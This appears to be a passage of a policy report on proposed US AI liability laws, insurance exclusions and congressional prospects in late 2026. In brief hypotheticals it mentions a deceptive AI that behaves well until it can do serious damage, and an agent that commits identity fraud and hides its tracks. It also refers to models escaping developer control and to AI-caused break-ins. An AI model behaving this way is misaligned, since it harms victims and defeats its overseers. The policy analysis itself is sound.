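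Weil acknowledges that current law is an obstacle to his proposal. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and a careful developer has shown neither. A legislature could drop that requirement, but the constitutional limits on punitive damages would be harder to avoid. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. Four years later, the court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. The most helpful precedent for Weil is a 1993 case in which the court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. However, that defendant had acted in deliberate bad faith.

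The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If it chose 0.02% rather than 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators face the same uncertainty, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is only partly convincing, because a regulator can order a sensible precaution based on a rough judgment that a risk is serious, while a jury has to turn its judgment into a dollar figure.

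His proposal also depends on having enough "warning shots", meaning smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. Suppose a court could collect at most $1 billion per accident. Punitive damages could then account for a catastrophe costing $1 trillion if 1,000 warning shots occur for every catastrophe, but only $10 billion if ten occur. A deceptive AI system that behaved well until it could do serious damage would produce no warning shots. Weil accepts that lawmakers might need to require government approval for new models if warning shots proved rare.

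Ball is less hopeful that liability can prevent catastrophes. He argues that managers tend to ignore extreme risks instead of spending money on them, and he suggests that a collective scheme like the one for nuclear power might eventually be needed. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and caps their liability. Weil rejects that model for AI. He argues that a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims quickly, but that it removes the financial reason to prevent the worst accidents. He adds that engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of much more capable AI.

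### Harms that lawsuits miss

Some harms have no suitable plaintiff. If AI systems flood an election with false stories, they may damage public debate, but no individual voter could normally sue for it. Other harms have a cause too remote for a court to recognize. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes a powerful model's weights. Competitors learn from the model, a leading developer rushes out its next system to stay ahead, and that system injures someone. The first company increased the danger, but no court would make it pay.

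Liability is also hard to enforce across borders. A developer could move to a country with weaker rules, and an American court can do little to a foreign company that has no assets in the United States. A treaty requiring countries to enforce each other's judgments would help, though Weil doubts that one with China is feasible. Governments that build or misuse AI are usually immune from lawsuits and respond more to politics than to the prospect of paying damages.

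According to Ramakrishnan, the threat of lawsuits also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, at a time when the public depends on them to find them. A worrying test result can help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about a hazard. Strict liability might weaken this effect, because the plaintiff would not need to prove what the company knew. Weil's punitive damages would strengthen it again, since an internal memo about a possible catastrophe could add billions of dollars to an award.

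One of the more serious objections to relying on lawsuits is that they may discourage companies from disclosing what went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their break-ins when they faced little prospect of paying damages for them. It is hard to know whether they would have been as open if each admission could have cost them money.

### Courts, contracts and regulators

Kenneth Abraham of the University of Virginia and Catherine Sharkey of New York University think courts can address AI harms without waiting for new regulation. They discussed their work the day after the midterms in a podcast titled *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*. As Ramakrishnan summarizes it, their paper, *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence to some AI harms and product liability, strict liability or no liability to others. On that approach, a single rule of strict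 liability for all harm by agents would probably be too broad.

Some plaintiffs' lawyers are also confident in existing law. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI providers, told Axios that consumer protection and product liability law can address much of the problem while Washington is gridlocked. He has an interest in this view, though the number of suits now under way lends it some support.

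The main drawback of relying on courts is that they decide one case at a time, often years after the injury. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told senators that existing law would work well in some respects, but that courts might respond slowly and leave victims without compensation. Weil shares this concern and therefore prefers legislation. Developers decide how much to spend on safety before anyone sues, so their decision depends on the liability they expect. A clear statute could change that expectation immediately.

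Legislators could also adopt a narrower form of strict liability. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would take this approach. A developer would pay if its AI system did something that would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. He imagines a user who asks an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities with fraudulent emails and covers its tracks. The developer would have to compensate the victims even if it had been careful, and the innocent user would owe nothing.

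Many torts depend on what the defendant knew or intended, so the bill includes a rule for treating software as if it had a state of mind. If a jury would infer intent from a human's conduct, it would presume the same intent for an AI system unless the developer showed otherwise. The careful developer in the worked example would then pay for its two remaining accidents only if the agent had behaved wrongfully, not if it had made an innocent mistake.

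Ball would give careful developers more protection. He considers defending the status quo the riskiest course for the industry, because judges could extend strict liability to AI without a vote in a legislature. Under one compromise he proposes, developers would accept a regulator in exchange for limits on liability. Another would protect any company that followed the industry's best practices, which is close to the rule Weil criticized Anthropic for proposing.

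Ball also sketches a system of contracts that AI systems would negotiate for developers and their business customers. A developer might offer generous coverage to a florist and much less to a hospital, in exchange for protection from tort claims. A reader replied that this doesn't address the central question of what a careless developer owes an injured stranger who never signed a contract. Ball suggests that the contracts could provide for third parties, but strangers, whom the CLAIM Act draft is mainly supposed to help, would have no part in the negotiations.

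Some supporters of liability, including Scott Bessent and David Sacks, want it *instead of* regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, agreed that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but objected that this is no argument against regulation. He also called liability pointless without suitable rules. That overstates the case, since the *Garcia* defendants settled without any special AI statute.

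Weil gives the best reason to put liability ahead of regulation. Regulators have to agree on how dangerous AI is before they can write good rules, but experts disagree widely. Liability doesn't require that agreement, because developers pay according to the damage their systems actually cause. In an earlier article, Ramakrishnan and two co-authors treated tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrived. He now calls for rules that would let government bodies or neutral experts check whether developers are properly investigating and reducing risks. These checks would address his worry about companies that avoid looking for risks.

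In the worked example, a regulator that knew about the $5 million safeguard could require it. The developer would then have to install it whether or not victims could prove carelessness, trace the agent or collect from a bankrupt company. Two strangers a year would still lose $2 million each, and Congress would still have to decide whether the careful developer owed them anything.

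## How companies, investors and insurers responded

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft do not appear to have published replies to the Democrats' November plans. Nor do NetChoice, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, which lobby for technology companies. The Reuters article on the plans quoted none of them. They may have commented elsewhere, or they may be waiting for a bill. For now, the best evidence of their views is how they responded to earlier bills. Their defenses in court are less useful, because a company can deny liability under existing law without opposing a new statute.

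Several companies opposed a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, which would have let the state's attorney general sue the largest developers for failing to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Meta objected that developers of open-weight models would be held responsible for other people's changes to those models. TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer and Communications Industry Association also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then decided that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

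Google has been helping to write state laws on chatbot safety while seeking exemptions, as McQue reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026). Although these are not liability bills, an exemption could still affect a lawsuit. In most states, breaking a safety law can be enough to prove carelessness, but a family suing over an exempt product would have to prove it another way.

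The companies' other commitments in the fall concerned AI safety in general and gave victims no new right to sue. OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow development, and executives signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### OpenAI and Anthropic in Illinois

In April 2026, OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed SB 3444, an Illinois bill to limit AI developers' liability. The bill would protect developers of the most advanced models if an accident killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply even if someone had used the model to make a biological or nuclear weapon. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), a developer would lose the protection only by causing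 the harm intentionally or recklessly. Developers would have to publish a safety plan, but the bill has no way to enforce this.

SB 3444 would reduce liability at almost the same level of harm where the Future of Life Institute's model bill would increase it. The table assumes that victims can prove their case, that nobody else was seriously hurt, and that the careless developer was not reckless.

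| Accident | Negligence law | SB 3444 | The institute's strict liability bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 deaths, careless developer | Pays | Pays | Pays, under existing law |
| 100 deaths, careless developer | Pays | Pays nothing | Pays |
| 100 deaths, careful developer | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays |

Under SB 3444, a careless developer could owe damages for 99 deaths but nothing for 100. The largest developers could pay billions of dollars before running out of money, so victims could lose substantial compensation even if a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the developer anyway. Munis does not mention any requirement that developers arrange money for victims in advance, as nuclear operators must.

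OpenAI told Wired that SB 3444 would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low", because defendants are usually liable for harm from highly dangerous activities even if they weren't at fault. Courts have not put AI development in that category, so she may be comparing the bill to too strict a standard. Even so, the bill would protect developers more than ordinary negligence law does.

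Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed another, SB 3261. That bill would require developers to publish public safety and child protection plans, and would make them liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Backing SB 3261 is probably easier for Anthropic than it would be for OpenAI, because Anthropic has long restricted its Claude chatbot to adults.

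Experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and it is unconfirmed whether either bill advanced after April. OpenAI said it hoped state laws would inform a national framework, so Congress could consider a similar limit.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft would also preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting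 for advanced AI, but not laws on child safety or civil rights.

Published accounts of the draft do not mention lawsuits for damages, so its effect on them is unconfirmed, but there is indirect evidence that it would not affect them. Anthropic said the draft represented the proposals in its June policy framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In that framework, Anthropic (2026) recommended that federal law on advanced AI should not preempt claims under state statutes or common law outside a few specific functions, such as testing models for catastrophic risks. It added that following federal rules should not by itself give a developer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions.

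If the draft follows that advice, a developer could pass every federal test and still lose a negligence suit, which is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's position in Illinois. The framework also suggested licensing outside evaluators, but the draft would let them certify themselves, as Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Because the draft doesn't follow the framework in every respect, only its wording can show whether it protects state claims.

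The rules on evaluators could also affect damages suits indirectly. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding checks. A developer could then present a favorable report to a jury as evidence of reasonable care, and the plaintiff would have to show that the check was too weak to be good evidence.

The draft would have a more direct effect on lawsuits that ask a court to stop a model. According to Hashim, it would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Florida, for example, has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The draft might block that request, depending on how a judge classified the risks, but Florida could presumably still seek penalties for past deception.

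After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The draft predates the election, so it is not a response to the Democrats' liability plans.

### The fall in technology shares

The technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index fell more than 5% on 5 November, two days after the election. Investors lost more than $2 trillion in market value, according to NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). Share prices had risen the day before, as investors were relieved that control of Congress was not in doubt.

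Reuters attributed the fall to investors' fears that the new Congress would slow AI development and to their doubts that companies' huge spending on AI would earn enough in return. The doubts about returns would exist even without a liability law.

The first explanation covers much more than liability. Voters had backed candidates who promised to oppose new data centers, which companies such as Meta and Alphabet need to keep developing AI. Democrats skeptical of AI also won state offices, including the governorship of Texas. NPR reported especially sharp falls at Tesla and SpaceX. Elon Musk, who heads both companies, had spent hundreds of millions of dollars supporting Republicans and could now face Democratic scrutiny.

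Timing also makes it hard to isolate the effect of liability. Reuters did not report the party's liability plans until the day after the drop, while the CLAIM Act draft and the Hawley-Murphy proposal had been public for about a month. The election may have made investors think such bills were more likely to pass, but it may also have made them think the same about rules on testing, energy and data centers.

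The size of the loss is another reason for caution. Tesla owed about $243 million, including punitive damages, in the Autopilot case in Florida, and it would take more than 8,000 such judgments to reach $2 trillion. This comparison does not rule out some effect, because liability can also reduce profits if companies delay products or remove popular features to avoid lawsuits. Better evidence would be a fall in share prices on a day when the text of a liability bill was the main news, especially if shares in companies selling AI agents fell further than those in chip makers.

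### How insurers treat AI losses

Liability insurance pays the damages, and often the legal fees, of a business that has harmed someone. General liability policies cover injuries and property damage. Many businesses also buy professional liability insurance for mistakes in their work and cyber insurance for hacking. Policies that do not mention AI leave open whether they cover it. Insurers call this problem "silent AI", a term used in the title of the law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*.

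Insurers have begun to respond by excluding AI from coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, made optional exclusions for generative AI available to US general liability insurers. By August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude the risk. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and that most businesses had not checked their policies.

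The broadest Verisk exclusion removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. Suppose a bakery asks a chatbot to plan its delivery round, and a driver rushing to stay on schedule hits a cyclist. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI, because courts often read that phrase to require only a loose connection. The bakery would reply that bad driving caused the accident and that courts read exclusions narrowly. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions.

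A think tank warned insurance brokers in September that policies that don't mention AI could also lead to disputes over claims under cyber, professional and third-party cover (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Insurers had not agreed on a standard approach. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has an interest in keeping AI insurable because brokers earn money by arranging cover, but businesses that buy insurance share that interest.

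Some insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up Armilla began offering AI liability policies backed by Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025. Typical prices in 2026 are unconfirmed. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, says insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) also reported that standard cyber controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's business benefits from that message, but if the figure is roughly right, insurers cannot simply reuse their computer security questions.

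Pricing is also difficult because many businesses use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI accident costing $100,000. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year:

10,000 × 0.01 × $100,000 = $10 million

If all the businesses use one model that has a 1% yearly chance of failing everywhere at once, the insurer's average cost is still $10 million a year. But it would pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the model failed. It would have to hold enough money to cover such a year, charge much higher premiums or refuse to insure the businesses.

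Insurance matters most to victims when the company that owes them money is small. Suppose a travel start-up's AI agent damages a hotel's booking system, and a court orders the start-up to pay $1.6 million. If the start-up has $200,000 and a $2 million policy that covers the accident, the hotel can collect the full amount. If the policy excludes AI, the hotel may get only the $200,000. An ordinary general liability policy might not help even without an AI exclusion, because the standard US form does not count electronic data as tangible property. Lawyers who work for a share of the damages may decline a case if they see no money to collect.

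A large developer can pay moderate claims itself but may not be able to pay hundreds of large ones. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower.

Insurance exclusions for AI could weaken the Democrats' bills. The AI LEAD Act would keep a deployer in a lawsuit when the developer could not pay, but that would do little for victims if the deployer had no insurance and few assets. Exclusions would also hinder the compulsory insurance that Gabriel Weil proposes. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) described insurance as a complement to clear liability, not a replacement. A clear law would help insurers predict when their customers must pay. Under strict liability, insurers would not have to predict how juries would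 judge a company's care, but they would have more claims to pay.

### The main arguments against liability bills

Companies have mostly argued against earlier bills and state regulation, not the November plans. They most often argue that liability would slow innovation. The senators who called for liability for rogue hacks replied that it would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks, according to Law360. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that negligence law could push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. His argument addresses objections to liability for careless companies. Scholars disagree about whether holding careful companies liable as well would shut down useful services.

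OpenAI cited **competition with China** in March 2025 when it asked the White House to override state AI rules. Supporters of liability can reply that Chinese companies selling in the United States would face the same law, and that the AI LEAD Act would make foreign developers appoint someone there to accept court papers. Axios reported that a European Union directive that applies from December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. American companies that sell in the EU will therefore face stricter liability there whatever Congress does. The industry's argument is stronger for open-weight models, because an American developer might have to pay for damage done by a model it gave away, while a Chinese competitor with no assets in the United States could ignore a similar judgment.

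**Small firms** have a reasonable complaint that the AI LEAD Act does not exempt them. Congress could limit a bill to large developers. Anthropic's framework, for example, would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a limit would protect start-ups, but people harmed by a start-up's agent would have to rely on existing law. Small firms can also be victims, and they would benefit from a bill that stopped large developers from passing costs to them by contract.

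Opponents also warn of **a flood of lawsuits**. New rights to sue would almost certainly bring more cases, especially if winning plaintiffs could recover their lawyers' fees, as the AI LEAD Act would allow. Supporters want some of those cases as a deterrent, and many suits are going ahead under current law anyway. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios. Companies have a better argument against overlapping claims, because the AI LEAD Act would let a family sue under both state and federal law while an attorney general brought a separate case over the same harm.

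## What it would take to pass a liability law

Democrats can pass a liability bill in the House without any Republican votes. In the Senate, they will need at least four Republicans to bring it to a final vote. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override the veto.

Altimari and Lesniewski (2026), in *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*, put the Democratic caucus at 56 senators, including two independents. Skinner (2026), in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, counted at least 259 House Democrats on 2 December, with three races undecided. In the Minnesota race, the Democrat led by 324 votes before a recount. The other two are runoffs in Louisiana on 12 December. If Democrats won all three, the number of House Republicans needed to override a veto would fall to 28.

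The table uses the 259 seats already decided and assumes that every member votes and no Democrat defects.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

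### From January to a House vote

Supporters of the AI LEAD Act and the Hawley-Murphy hacking bill would have to reintroduce them in January, and Trahan would have to introduce the CLAIM Act for the first time. Each bill would then go to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote.

In the House, the Judiciary Committee handles most changes to hacking law and to people's right to sue, while Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection. Trahan's bill could go to either or both, and she sits on Energy and Commerce. The law firm Jenner & Block expects Jamie Raskin of Maryland to chair House Judiciary, according to its guide to the new committees, *Democrats Flip the Senate*. Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island plans to succeed the retiring Dick Durbin as the top Democrat on Senate Judiciary, which received the AI LEAD Act. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the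 senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, is in line to chair it. None of these posts is final until the new Congress organizes.

Hearings are the part of the process Democrats can control without Trump's approval. Most House chairs can issue subpoenas (orders to testify or hand over documents) on their own. Under current rules, the chairs of Senate Judiciary and Senate Commerce generally need either the senior Republican's agreement or a committee vote, which a united Democratic majority would win. K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) noted that House committees usually reflect the party balance of the whole chamber, so Democrats could heavily outnumber Republicans when executives testify.

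Reuters reported in November that Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX in October to describe their security practices and report unintended actions by their AI tools. Companies can answer such letters vaguely, but a witness who lies under oath at a hearing risks prison, and a plaintiff's lawyer can later use an executive's testimony in court. Hearings could help people who are already suing, even if no bill passes. The most useful testimony for a bill's sponsors would cover the facts that the proposed standards depend on, such as what it costs to monitor an agent and what staff knew before a break-in.

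Once a committee approves a bill, House leaders can bring it to the floor and pass it by a simple majority. They could lose 41 Democrats and still have 218 votes. Disagreements like the one over Trahan's June draft, which three House Democrats declined to support, would probably not stop a bill there.

### Sixty votes in the Senate

Senators can prolong debate on most bills to prevent a vote, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate takes 60 votes no matter how many senators are present, so supporters need one more Republican vote for each Democrat who is absent or opposed.

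Josh Hawley is the most likely Republican supporter, since he led both the AI LEAD Act and the hacking bill. Finding three more is harder. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee cosponsored the AI LEAD Act, but she ran for governor in 2026. Mike Rounds of South Dakota joined Cantwell in writing to the White House about AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The letter asked for a comprehensive approach to safety and cyber threats, which is much less than supporting lawsuits against developers. John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican leader, told reporters in September that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without slowing American AI, but he too was discussing prevention rather than liability.

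Sarah Binder, who studies the filibuster at the Brookings Institution, argued in Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* that a bill written to attract four Republicans might move so far from the Democrats' starting point that it attracted a dozen or more, because few senators are near the ideological center. For a liability bill, that could mean dropping strict liability and making developers pay only if they were careless. Such a bill would be easier to pass but would do less for someone harmed by a careful developer's agent.

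Democrats could avoid the problem by changing the filibuster, which takes only a simple majority. That looks less likely since Chuck Schumer beat Chris Van Hollen, who had called for changes to it, for the Senate Democratic leadership. Binder doubts that Democrats will abolish the filibuster, because Trump could still veto their bills and a future Republican majority could also pass bills by simple majority. *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) lists Chris Murphy, Hawley's partner on the hacking bill, as a member of Schumer's team, so that bill will have a sponsor close to the people who schedule votes.

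### Overriding a veto

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. This would be harder in the Senate, where Democrats would need a quarter of the 44 Republicans, than in the House, where they would need a little over a sixth of the Republicans.

Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute told Stevenson that Trump is "at sort of his weakest point of either of his two terms". Wallach now considers coalitions of that size conceivable, particularly for proposals that would return power from the president to Congress. Liability bills mostly give power to injured people, juries and state attorneys general, so Republicans who want to strengthen Congress would have no special reason to support them.

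### Adding liability to a bill that must pass

Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could insert AI rules into routine bills that Congress has to pass every year. The usual candidates are the annual defense bill and government funding bills. A president cannot veto part of a bill, so Trump would have to accept the liability provision or veto the whole bill.

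In December 2020 Trump vetoed a must-pass defense bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230. Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only successful override of his first term. A must-pass bill can evidently win Republican votes against Trump, but those Republicans wanted the defense bill, and they might have been less willing to override him if it had also imposed costs on a major industry.

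The defense bill can also be filibustered, so it normally needs 60 votes to advance in the Senate, and negotiators often drop provisions that could endanger it. Republican leaders tried to use the 2025 defense bill to block state AI laws and gave up after members of both parties objected. A change to the hacking law might have a better chance than a product liability rule for chatbots, because defense bills regularly deal with cybersecurity. But Congress usually finishes the defense bill in December, so a provision in next year's bill might not become law until the end of 2027.

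Democrats have less to gain from budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority. Senate rules let opponents remove provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, and these would almost certainly include a rule about who pays injured people.

### What the administration supports

The administration has praised liability under existing law and opposed new binding rules, a position Scott Bessent and David Sacks defend. On 14 September Trump said the government already had adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, took this to suggest that Trump would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI.

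In place of such rules, the administration relies on the voluntary safety accord that AI executives signed on 29 September. A company that publicly promised safeguards and did not provide them might face a claim for deception, but someone harmed by its agent would still have to sue under existing tort law.

The White House's AI task force used stronger language on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip. Besides demanding immediate disclosure, it told companies to "remedy any and all harm" and said it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility. Eastland described the possible consequences as unspecified. Read literally, the warning goes further than tort law. Hugging Face, for example, might recover nothing in a negligence suit for the cost of rebuilding its servers, although that cost is plainly harm. But a task force statement cannot create a right to damages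 that a court would enforce.

Democrats could quote that statement to support a bill requiring developers to compensate their agents' victims. The administration could answer with its March framework, which opposes open-ended liability and would not make developers responsible for other people's misuse. A bill limited to harm that an agent causes on its own, without a malicious user, would avoid the objection about misuse, but strict liability would still invite the objection that liability is open-ended.

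White House spokeswoman Lauren Bis told Stevenson that Trump was willing to work with Democrats, though not on what she called "radical left policies". Any liability bill Trump would sign would probably confirm responsibilities the administration says companies already have and give the industry something in return.

### Preemption as the price of a deal

In return, the industry most wants federal preemption of state AI laws, so that companies can follow one set of rules instead of 50. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues that a federal AI law could help consumers and companies only if it is a "unifying, preemptive statute", because differing state rules are costly and confusing.

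Many supporters of AI regulation think preempting state laws is too much to concede. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. He argues that states have protected the public from technology companies while Congress has stalled. Many Republicans have also defended state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

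Even so, both 2026 proposals that Democrats and Republicans negotiated together include preemption. This is the best evidence that a deal would require some preemption, though the proposals differ on how much.

**The Great American AI Act**, the June discussion draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not state laws on how people use and deploy AI. The *Frequently Asked Questions* from Trahan's office says the draft would also preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims, and that its preemption would expire after three years so that Congress would have to revisit the subject. Two more Democrats and two more Republicans joined in releasing the draft.

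The draft would require large developers to hire licensed organizations to check their safety plans, and it would make those organizations immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. If an auditor carelessly approved a dangerous model, victims could sue only the developer and other companies involved. The summary lists fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that break the safety rules, but no new legal claim for injured people. Trahan's CLAIM Act would create one, and she could try to combine it with this draft.

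The Senate draft came out of talks among Thune, Republican Ted Cruz of Texas and Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota. It would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that nobody had published the text.

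"Duty of care" may mean something different in the Senate proposal than in a negligence suit, where a company that breaches its duty owes money to the person it hurt. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. It is unconfirmed whether a victim could sue over a breach. If only the government could enforce the duty, the bill would add a safety rule but no new way for victims to get compensation.

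Blackburn's draft would let people sue developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg pointed out that it would preserve any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", which would protect ordinary negligence suits in state court. Some parts would override conflicting state laws, while the parts on children's safety would let states go further. Its supporters wanted a single federal rulebook, but the firm warned clients not to assume they could stop working to comply with state AI laws. The draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, which would end any argument that the statute protects chatbot replies.

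**Cantwell's October framework** is a set of six principles, not a bill. It calls for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and developer accountability (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). "Accountability" could mean government fines, private lawsuits or both.

| Proposal | State AI laws it would block | State injury suits | New claim for injured people |
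|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Those on model development, for three years | Preserved | None in the summary |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Those on certain risks from advanced models | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Blackburn's draft | Those that conflict with some of its provisions | Common-law claims preserved | Yes |
| Cantwell's framework | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

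### How a broad clause could end a lawsuit

Suppose Congress passed a law that barred states from imposing "any requirement" on the safety of AI models and did not mention lawsuits. Parents in Ohio then sue a developer for negligence because its chatbot helped their child plan a suicide. The parents might assume that the federal law does not affect their case, because no Ohio statute regulates chatbots in this example.

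The developer would reply that an award of damages is itself a requirement, because it forces the company to change its design or keep paying. The Supreme Court accepted that argument in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A balloon catheter had burst during Charles Riegel's heart procedure, and he sued its maker under New York common law. Federal law barred states from adding to the requirements federal regulators had set for such devices. The court held that "requirement" included the duties behind his negligence and strict liability claims, so he lost.

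Slightly different wording can produce the opposite result. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine maker after a boat propeller killed his wife. The federal boating statute blocked any state "law or regulation" on boat safety that differed from federal rules. The court let the suit continue. It decided that the phrase "law or regulation" did not include common-law claims, partly because another section expressly preserved them.

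A sentence preserving lawsuits is therefore valuable but may not be enough. Federal car safety law had one, but in 2000 the Supreme Court still ruled against Alexis Geier, who had sued Honda because her 1987 car had no driver's airbag. Regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a verdict against Honda for not choosing airbags would have interfered with that policy. An AI developer could make a similar argument if a federal agency had deliberately let companies choose among several safeguards and the parents claimed that only one of them was reasonable.

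If the statute also created a federal claim like the one in the AI LEAD Act, the Ohio parents could still sue under that. If it contained only testing rules and preemption, they might have no claim for damages, even if the developer had plainly been careless. Sponsors who wanted to protect such families could state in the law that it leaves state damages claims in place and that following federal rules is not a defense to those claims. The Obernolte-Trahan summary covers the first point but not the second.

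### The state laws at stake

The most important state law for injured people is the ordinary common law of negligence and product liability, but a few states have added statutes on AI. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it is not responsible because the system acted autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability and its share of the fault. California's SB 243, which requires chatbot operators to have a suicide protocol, lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In Utah, a company cannot excuse a breach of the state's consumer protection laws by blaming generative AI.

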